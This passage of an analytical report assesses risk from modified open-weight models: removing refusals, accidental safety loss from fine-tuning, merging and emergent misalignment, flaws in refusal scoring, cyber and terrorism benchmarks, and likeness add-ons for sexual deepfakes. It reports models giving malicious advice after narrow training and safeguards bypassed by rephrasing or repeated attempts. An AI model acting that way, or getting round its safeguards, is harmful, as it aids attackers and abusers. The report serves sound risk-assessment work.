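Removing refusals can also damage ability directly. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared four reasoning models before and after their refusals were removed, on competition maths, graduate-level science and hard reasoning problems. With two exceptions, the modified models did worse, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. The paper attributes this to refusal and general ability partly sharing the same internal representation. A loss of this size is a poor reason for reassurance about strong models. In the invented example, a 20% loss would cut the strong model's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.72 and its help from 0.855 to 0.684, still far above the 0.18 it gave with its safeguards intact.

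Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but he didn't test them on any. His evidence is that 0.6% of their responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, which shows only that the models still produced readable text.

Popular models don't always work, either. *Bolo* (2026) used Hugging Face's standard code to try to run models with above-average downloads on the site. Many failed, for reasons too varied for any single fix. These were models of all kinds, not specifically stripped ones, and some may only have needed different software. Still, such failures can distort a safety test. Sokhansanj counted errors and nonsense as non-compliance, and under that rule a completely broken model would look completely safe. It makes sense to check that a model can answer some ordinary questions before counting the lack of a response as a refusal.

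### Changes that nobody intended

People can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. Later research, which Han and Takahashi review, offers several explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If a hobbyist then trains the model on thousands of examples in which the assistant begins the task immediately, such openings become more likely for every request, including harmful ones.

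Training on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour well outside that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes similar models, made by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on datasets of different sizes. The dataset of 800 examples produced the most toxic model, with an average toxicity of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

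A hobbyist could easily put together 800 examples. But GPT-4o is a closed model, so the experiment doesn't show how often hobbyists cause this in open-weight ones. Even the worst model's average was towards the low end of the scale. Emergent misalignment can appear in answers to harmless questions, so an assessor who tests only harmful requests may miss it. The assessor should also ask everyday questions about money, health or family, choosing subjects that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

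Merging can pass on a change that the person doing it doesn't know about. Someone who combines a fiction model with a coding model may not know that one of them descends from a model whose refusals were removed. If one parent has lost its refusals, the merged model takes on a share of that loss. Testers can't tell from the size of that share how many refusals will survive, so they need to test the merged model itself.

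There is little evidence on whether merging makes models less safe. Sokhansanj suggests that it can. The most compliant model he tested was a merge, and it complied more often than one of its parents, which he also tested. Merging may have caused the extra compliance, but it could equally have come from a parent he didn't test.

### What community fine-tunes gained and lost

Han and Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology published the broadest of these comparisons in November 2026. They began with about 2,700 descendants of four small models on Hugging Face. A keyword filter cut these to about 1,300, and a language model then scored how well each description documented the model's task, method, data and safety. They read the highest-scoring descriptions and chose a varied selection, which left 14 models from two families, including the originals.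 They also added five models from each of two larger families.

They tested all of these on 15 public benchmarks containing 12,538 prompts. The table gives the average difference between each original and its descendants, in points out of 100. A minus sign means the descendants did worse.

| Original model | Descendants | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
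|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The most consistent loss was in knowledge and reasoning. Safety scores fell in two model families and rose slightly in the other two. Most of the small Qwen models became worse at accepting harmless requests. One of them, tuned to operate other software, scored 18 points higher on safety than the original model but almost 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests, so it had probably just become more likely to refuse any request. Another, trained on harmful data, lost less than 3 points on safety, far less than the programming model in the same family.

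The losses in the first row are probably too large because the eight "descendants" include the pre-trained Llama from which Meta made the instruction-trained original. Han and Takahashi included it to test their repair on it, but it isn't a fine-tune of the original and it had the worst scores in the group. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyber misuse.

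A second model had nearly the same pattern of losses, so its maker may also have started from the pre-trained version. If so, that model should be excluded too, which leaves six that lost 1.3 points on harmful requests and gained 4.3 on cyber misuse.

These averages are weak evidence of how common accidental damage is. The selection favours well-documented models and deliberately mixes ordinary fine-tunes with some whose makers wanted to weaken the safeguards. The ability scores of the smallest models are also hard to interpret, because the original Llama 1B scored only 16.9 out of 100. The results do support testing each model individually, since neither a model's stated purpose nor the safety notes in its description predicted how it would score.

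Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the damage. They estimated the original model's refusal direction, which abliteration removes, and saved a small LoRA-style change that strengthens it. The same file can be added to any fine-tune of that model without further training.

On the small Llama models, the repair raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, higher than the original's 55.8. It recovered about 55% of the loss across all four measures, though three of the eight models ended up worse overall. For the small Qwen models, it recovered about 36%. It helped the larger models less, recovering about 10% for Llama 8B and making the 27-billion-weight Qwen models very slightly worse overall. Those Qwen models gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 points on accepting harmless requests and 2.5 points on knowledge and reasoning.

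Some of the repair's safety gain therefore came from making models refuse more in general. An older method based on adding a "safety vector" did equally well overall on the small Llama models, with a smaller gain in safety but no loss in accepting harmless requests. Both gains may be smaller outside the laboratory, because Han and Takahashi estimated the refusal direction from 60% of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, and they didn't test the repair against people trying to get round it. Anyone with the weights can leave the file out, so the repair is a tool for organisations that want a safer model and is separate from research on tamper resistance.

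### How the tests go wrong

Many tests check for refusals by searching the model's answer for phrases such as "I cannot". This method may count an answer as a refusal when the model opens with a warning and then does what the user asked. It can also count a useless answer as compliance because the answer avoids the stock phrases. Young cites a comparison of how well automatic judges agree with people, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a model built to classify safety scored 0.61, and language models trained as judges scored about 0.81.

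Keyword matching seems to work better on unmodified models. On six of them, it came within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge. On a modified model, according to an unreviewed report that Young cites, keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals in every hundred answers, while a language model found more than 33. If this pattern is general, the error is larger for modified models, and the assessor will attribute to the modification a change that partly comes from the scoring method. Young's own tests suggest a less consistent error, with keyword counts about right on average but off by 7 points for a typical model.

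Language models can be poor judges as well. When Sokhansanj compared judges, Llama 3.3 agreed with him on only 68.3% of answers, even though the question was simply whether the model had complied. Han and Takahashi used three judges and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on just 22.4% of nearly 276,000 answers, and any two of them agreed between 36% and 54% of the time. Some answers that opened with an apology and a refusal were labelled as compliance, and some that opened like instructions were labelled as refusals. Using one judge instead of three could turn the repair's safety gain on the small models into a loss. Differences of two or three points in their results therefore mean little, and it is hard to say how large a difference would be convincing, because no person labelled a sample of the answers. It would help a great deal to have two people label a few hundred answers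 without knowing which model wrote them.

The choice of test requests can also reverse a result. Young found that, after the same modifications, Google's newer Gemma model kept more of its refusals than the older one on requests for malicious code, but fewer on public test sets.

Most of these tests also use each request only once, in plain words, whereas real users rephrase. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) put the same harmful requests to small models in several styles. An ordinary, unstripped Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Another small model complied with at most 58.8% in any style. For a persistent user, stripping a model like the Qwen one would therefore add much less than tests with direct requests suggest. This may not hold for stronger models.

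Whole conversations are harder to test than single requests. A user can ask follow-up questions and point out mistakes, which may affect the model's ability to do a task as well as its willingness. But once the modified model and its parent give different first answers, the user's next message has to differ too, so the assessor is no longer giving both models the same requests. The assessor can fix all the user's messages in advance, though this makes the conversations less realistic. Alternatively, the assessor can have a person or a program pursue the same goal with each model many times and compare the success rates.

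## How to judge whether modified language models add to cyber and terrorist risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that assessors should measure marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with alternatives such as a search engine, an older hacking tool or a closed model. A safety-stripped model can answer every harmful request in a test and still make no difference to crime, because the people who misuse it might have managed just as well with those alternatives. When the researchers reviewed earlier studies of misuse, they found that most hadn't made this comparison in full.

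### Marginal risk and four levels of evidence

Under this method, an assessor first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The assessor then estimates how much of that harm happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The next steps are to examine the evidence that open models add to the harm and to consider how easily defenders could adapt. The assessor also states the assumptions behind the assessment so that others can dispute them.

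In an invented example, 200 fraudsters use a stripped model to write scam emails, and 12 of the fraudsters (6%) succeed. Without the model, 20 would have given up and the other 180 would have used older tools, with 9 (5%) succeeding. The model's marginal effect is therefore 3 frauds, although police who counted every case involving the model would find 12. If the model also helped a bank's staff stop 5 other frauds, it would reduce fraud overall.

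Assessors should choose a baseline that fits the decision they are judging. For a developer's release of the weights, they should compare a world that has the open-weight model with one that doesn't. If a hobbyist later removes the model's safeguards, they should compare the modified version with the original, which anyone can already download. For example, if the original would have written the same phishing emails, the modification didn't add to that risk.

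Evidence about misuse comes at four levels.

| Level | Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model could help | Tests of the model |
| Interest | People discuss using it | Posts on forums and in chat rooms |
| Use | Someone used it in an attack or a plot | Files on a seized computer, a hosting company's records, a model's name inside malicious code |
| Effect | Its use made a difference | A comparison with what the person could have done otherwise |

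Marginal risk is a claim about effect. Much of the public argument tries to reach it directly from test results, which show only capability.

### What open-weight models can do in cyber tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on hacking tasks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

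The shorter figure comes from 70 self-contained tasks. A data analyst with little security knowledge might solve the easiest, and the hardest need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The longer figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

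The 4-to-7-month range applies to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model that was 7 months older and wasn't among the strongest even when it came out.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached the same view of GLM-5.2, rating its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

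These simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They contain a deliberate route to the goal, nobody is defending them, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it that initial access.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a much larger step. Z.ai announced it in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had restricted to selected security teams in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working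 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains commercially if customers and governments think open ones are dangerous. But assessors outside the company also found a big improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note.

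GLM-5.3 improved unevenly. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws that the two institutes had used on K3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai itself says the model is weaker at the deeper stages of exploitation. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests into one index and places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI used different tests, so this result doesn't mean the gap has widened since AISI measured it.

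The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne (2026), in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, notes that it still trailed the leading models.

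Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of this type. In a separate exercise, it planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could reveal what had changed. Memory doesn't help in this way with an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the memorized version contains the flaw too. Scores on planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds new ones. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap.

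*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the most realistic test, in which GLM-5.3 attacked six successive releases of the Firefox browser offline. The model worked from flaws that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had fixed in its public code, but the fixes hadn't yet reached users. It succeeded against all six releases, using about $1,000 of computing for each. A similar effort against Google Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. For the latest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in October after Epoch reported it.

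The $1,000 is the cost of each attack after setup. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. A criminal might spend far less because they wouldn't need a controlled experiment, but someone would still have to do the setup and then lure people to a malicious page. The result is still only evidence of capability, though it is more convincing than a score on a simulated network.

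### How much removing the refusals adds

All of these results come from models with their developers' safety training intact, yet the models hardly ever refused. This is very important for judging how much risk hobbyists add by modifying such models.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Epoch met no refusals in the Firefox experiment. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. When SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful purposes, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

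Removing refusals from a model that never refuses can't make it more compliant. The tests that found no refusals may slightly understate how often the model refuses, since Epoch presented its task as a security exercise and other testers may have done something similar. Fasano and colleagues did encounter safeguards in GLM-5.3, but simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. On those figures, removing the safeguards completely would raise the success rate by at most 36 percentage points, and would not raise it for the most effective technique. Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 with such weak safeguards therefore matters far more for cyber misuse of the model than anything a hobbyist did to the copies.

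Biology may be different. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, which implies that it blocked some. SaferAI got a different result, presumably because it asked different questions. Stripping could also add much more to a model trained to refuse cyber attacks reliably, so the small effect for GLM-5.3 can't be assumed to hold for open-weight models in general.

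Other kinds of modification might matter more than removing refusals. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, says that attackers can strip the safety training from open-weight models and then fine-tune them for attacks, making them more useful than closed ones. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements.

A closed model that scores higher than an open one in a test may still be less useful to a criminal. When the two institutes tested the strongest American models, they switched off the companies' safeguards to find out what the models could do, but people with ordinary accounts get the models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. The existence of a stronger closed model therefore doesn't reduce the marginal risk of an open model to zero.

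### Who can run the strongest models

A model has to fit in memory. A four-bit copy takes half as many gigabytes as the model has billions of weights:

- 8 billion weights take about 4 gigabytes.
- 700 billion take about 350 gigabytes.
- 2.8 trillion take about 1,400 gigabytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The smallest of these runs on an ordinary laptop. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the second size for the base of GLM-5.3, and the third is the size of Kimi K3. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory is large for a home computer, and someone would need 11 of them for GLM-5.3 and 44 for K3, not counting the memory needed for the conversation itself.

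The models that worry governments are mostly not the ones that hobbyists modify. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' count of stripped models. Nothing in the GLM-5.3 results suggests that a stripped model of that size could break into a browser. An assessor who counts every stripped model as if it were as capable as the largest open-weight ones will overstate the threat.

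The separation isn't permanent. Z.ai has also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The personal blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates that the hardware to run Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000, which is expensive for a hobby but well within reach of a small criminal group. However, the results for Firefox and for Irregular's scenarios come from the full model, so Flash would need its own tests. A model's large size doesn't prevent modification. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports experiments on removing refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

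Hosted services remove the hardware problem and charge low prices based on the amount of text processed. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Hosting companies can still monitor requests and close accounts, but they may choose not to. In Epoch's experiment, no hosting company, including Z.ai, stopped the researchers, although their activity was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

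A very large stripped model is therefore most likely to reach many people through someone who can afford to host it and doesn't care what customers ask. A hobbyist might produce the modified weights, or show that the modification is possible, while the host provides access.

### Terrorism and the comparison with web search

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tries to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, piloted a new benchmark in July 2026. It asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The testers stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be researchers.

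The models refused 57% of requests outright. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all responses gave useful help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

Two of the 27 models were safety-stripped versions that anyone could download. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. Across all 27, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those from users claiming to be researchers. A user who lied about their purpose could therefore get a good part, but not most, of the compliance that stripping provides. Compared with a 42% baseline, stripping adds roughly 47 to 58 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the baseline averages many different models instead of using the original version of each stripped model.

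This effect is much larger than the one stripping has on GLM-5.3's willingness to do cyber tasks, apparently because developers train models to refuse requests on some subjects far more firmly than on others. Models in the pilot refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection. A stripped model would therefore add the most risk on explosives, provided that its answers were correct.

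To test whether the answers went beyond public information, Tech Against Terrorism had a program run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded how the answers differed from it. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, it also considered accuracy. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information, and nine of those gave accurate and usable instructions.

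Few tests of harmful requests include such a comparison, and this one directly addresses the objection that everything is on the internet anyway. But the result depends on how good the search was. If the program missed a manual that a determined person would have found, the comparison overstates the model's uplift. Counting models with "at least one" such answer also makes the total sensitive to grading mistakes. If a model gave 20 answers on these subjects and each had a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, there would be a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.98²⁰). The graders also assessed only text, and turning a correct instruction into a working weapon takes materials, practical skill and luck in avoiding detection.

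Tech Against Terrorism argues for more benchmarks built by specialists, so it has a stake in the result. It thinks the search objection misses a more important effect. People who are radicalising themselves rarely need one decisive fact, it argues, but a model might settle a doubt, correct a mistake or treat the plan as serious, and these small effects could add up over a long conversation. That could well be right, but the pilot can't show it because it used single questions. A test would have to follow whole conversations and ideally compare them with what the same person gets from an online extremist group, which also offers encouragement.

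Other specialists doubt that AI will change terrorism much. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argued that it makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Tech Against Terrorism replied that a stripped frontier model on private hardware fits that description almost perfectly. Memory requirements weaken that reply, at least for now, because the stripped models that run cheaply and simply on a laptop are less powerful than those near the frontier.

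The pilot is evidence of capability and willingness. Evidence of actual use comes from Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker, which by July 2026 contained more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They show that people used AI, but not that those people would have failed without it.

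The totals also don't separate closed models from open ones, or stripped models from intact ones, so they can't show that any of the cases involved a stripped open-weight model. Counting the tools wouldn't show what share of cases involved such models either, because most people who want help from AI will start with a familiar commercial chatbot.

### The argument over October 2026

In early October 2026 Lambert argued that events had already tested the warnings about open-weight models. He said that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview seem dangerous in April, and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview, although he expected that this would have accelerated existing trends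 and led to more security incidents.

This argument is more relevant than another benchmark because it concerns actual effects, but it allowed too little time for them to appear. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, victims often learn of a break-in months later, and investigators take longer still to work out how it happened. A quiet month rules out an immediate collapse of the internet's security, but not a steady increase in successful attacks.

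Later that month, however, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, and people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but gives it less weight because the industry has a long history of such thefts. In a podcast five days before that piece, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), he and Florian Brand had already asked whether they had been wrong.

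He answered that he largely stood by the earlier piece, "but I'm nervous about it". He gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. He still rejected the stronger predictions of disaster. The disruption had so far affected organisations that run large digital products, and he distinguished that from public infrastructure going down.

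The October disclosures are weaker evidence against his original claim than they may seem. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, usually made by someone trying to get it fixed. If defenders used AI to search all the world's important software, disclosures would rise sharply even if crime stayed the same. Anthropic says that the defenders to whom it gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, so a closed model alone can produce a wave like this. The disclosures do create danger, because every published fix also shows attackers where to look, and Epoch's Firefox experiment shows how quickly an open-weight model can make use of that information. But we would need to know which flaws criminals exploited, and with what tools, to count the disclosures as harm from open-weight models.

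Saxe, a security specialist, thinks defenders will gain more from AI than attackers will, because they are far more numerous, have far more computing power, control the software and can check it before release. He also thinks defenders have more reason to change, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means and so gain less from AI. He points out that AI good enough to write persuasive scam messages has been available for years without transforming crime. He wrote that, as of July, threat reports from the big AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly showed AI improving existing methods.

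Saxe's point about skilled teams supports his conclusion less than he suggests. If experts can already break into any system, the added risk comes mainly from less skilled people who couldn't before, and a capable and obedient model helps them most. The number of defenders is also a poor guide to how fast they act. A browser company can deliver a fix within a week, while a small hospital may run the old version for years. Saxe recognises that speed of adoption is what matters, and he wants the security profession to focus on basic faults such as missing two-step login and out-of-date software, which is sound advice whether or not he is right about the balance.

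Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that privately run agents at GLM-5.2's level could let criminals manage teams of hacking programs through every stage of a break-in. In his July post, which came before GLM-5.3 and the October disclosures, he accepts that stronger American open-weight releases would make attackers more capable. He supports such releases anyway, because he thinks it more dangerous for democracies to run much of their infrastructure on models under indirect Chinese control. That judgement depends on a view of China, not on any measurement of cyber crime, so someone could reject it and still accept everything he says about attack and defence.

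For hobbyists, the most useful part of his case is that the calculation should include the benefit to defenders. Security testers need models that will write and run attacks, and a stripped model on a private computer lets them do this without sending a client's secrets to another company. Nobody has measured how large that benefit is. If the original GLM-5.3 already does the same work without refusing, the stripped copy adds little for either testers or criminals.

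### What investigators have attributed to modified models

An assessor should ask in each case whether the model was open-weight and whether anyone had modified it. News reports often conflate the two. In July 2025, for example, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands on infected computers, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. The case is evidence that a serious attacker used an open-weight model, but it is not evidence about hobbyists' modifications, because the software called an unmodified Qwen model through a hosting service. It is also weak evidence that the model had much effect, since the attackers could have written the commands themselves.

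The cases that do concern stripped models provide weaker evidence. The cybercrime forum exchange about a tool that removes guardrails shows interest. The pro-ISIS chat-room user's claim to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model comes closer to evidence of use, but nobody has confirmed it. Malicious applications posted on GitHub, some of which run on open-weight models, fall between interest and use, because publishing a tool doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack.

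Lambert doesn't attribute any of the October cases (the PHP and GitLab flaws and the Binance theft) to a modified model. The only link between the PHP disclosures and the launch of a cheaper "unrestricted" model is that they happened in the same week. Of all the cases in this section, the chat-room claim comes closest to an attributed use of a modified model, but none of them provides evidence that such a model had an effect.

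That shouldn't be very reassuring, because most AI misuse comes to light through conversations stored on the provider's servers. Anthropic could describe criminals and spies using Claude because it had their conversations. When someone runs a stripped model on a private computer, no provider receives a record. Public case reports will therefore underrepresent modified models relative to closed ones, by an unknown amount.

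Investigators can still find such evidence if they seize a computer that contains a stripped model and the suspect's saved conversations with it. They can compare the model file with public copies to find out who produced it and which parent model it came from. They can then put the suspect's questions to the parent, both as written and reworded, and have someone of similar skill look for the answers online. If the parent answers most of the questions, the stripping made little difference. If the parent refuses, the online search fails, and the suspect acted on what the stripped model said, the police have good evidence of an effect. They should save the full conversations, even though a prosecutor may need only the most incriminating answer, because assessing the model's effect also requires its wrong answers.

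## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery from community image models

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person who didn't agree to it. No other harm from hobbyists' modified models is as well documented. A deepfake is harmful in itself, whereas a text model's advice does harm only if someone acts on it. Modified image models are also easier to link to a victim, because uploaders often name the file after the person it imitates.

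### How an add-on reproduces a likeness

Most open-weight image models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears, with the words of the request steering each step. Their weights encode which visual features go with which words, so a model can draw "a woman on a beach" without having seen that particular woman or beach. But it can't draw a private individual by name, because its training never connected her name to her face. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, note that the most widely used family of open image models draws even named public figures fairly poorly without further training.

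A likeness add-on, usually a LoRA trained on photographs of one person, lets an image model depict that person. The model can already draw faces, bodies and light, so the add-on only has to push it towards one face. Once a user loads the add-on, the model can place that face in any scene it can draw, including scenes that none of the photographs showed.

Users can load several add-ons together, so a person's likeness may come from one uploader's file while the ability to draw explicit scenes comes from the underlying model or another uploader's add-on. Anyone who downloads a likeness file can therefore use it to make sexual images, even if its publisher never did.

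### Counting likeness models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted these files on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRAs. Uploaders used the tag loosely; more than 1,000 of the models also had tags linking their targets to Instagram, and one target had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

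The Oxford team also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of them imitated a real person, and 96% of those targeted women. Roughly nine in ten were on Civitai.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 33,804 add-ons marked as depicting real people on Civitai in January 2025. That was 15% of all add-ons on the site and within 2% of the Oxford figure. The two University of Zurich researchers gathered data on 231,252 models and 40.6 million images, and used the site's own marker for models of real people instead of uploaders' tags. The agreement matters because one of the Oxford researchers worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed image generators. The two totals cover largely the same files, so they can't be added together.

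To find out whom the add-ons imitated, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept a result only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. This left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers for women and public figures for men. Language models can recognise only people with some public record, so the method would have missed private individuals.

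Neither team made any images with the models, so neither could measure how many people used them for pornography. Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5% of the celebrity models and "nude" on 0.2%. Those figures probably greatly understate sexual use, because Civitai already banned sexual images of real people and uploaders had good reason to leave such tags off. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of all images on the site rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That share can't be applied to likeness models, because most of the site's models don't imitate real people and about a third carry the tag "anime".

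The uploaders look like hobbyists. The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one, though one account had uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled about $1,500 across all the models, too little to give uploaders much reason to make them, though some may have earned money elsewhere.

### What survived the deletions

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported, using the Zurich team's data, that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, well above the 33,804 flagged in January. Uploaders had added almost 2,400 in December, and four more months at that rate would bring the total to only about 43,000. Faster growth, or models the marker had missed, could explain the rest of the difference.

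Volunteers copied many of the models before they disappeared. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under generic names, chosen so that people searching for a celebrity would not find them. Its reporter traced them using the Zurich team's list of deleted models, which gave each file's original name and digital fingerprint. An exact copy keeps its fingerprint when someone renames it, so a match proves that a file called "test model" used to carry an actress's name.

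The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the deleted models. More certainly survive, since the reporter could count only the copies he could trace, and people also keep files on their own machines. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues examined 1,451 explicitly sexual models that users of an anonymous forum had shared. Nearly all the links led to one archive, where 63% of the models were still available after their original host had deleted them at least once. Deletion may still have discouraged casual users, but nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban.

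Likeness models can have uses other than pornography. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, which someone might well want for satire. In other cases the pornographic purpose is explicit. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, describes one account with more than a dozen add-ons for making nude images of political figures, including members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names also specified a base model that people mainly use for pornography.

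### Whom the images show

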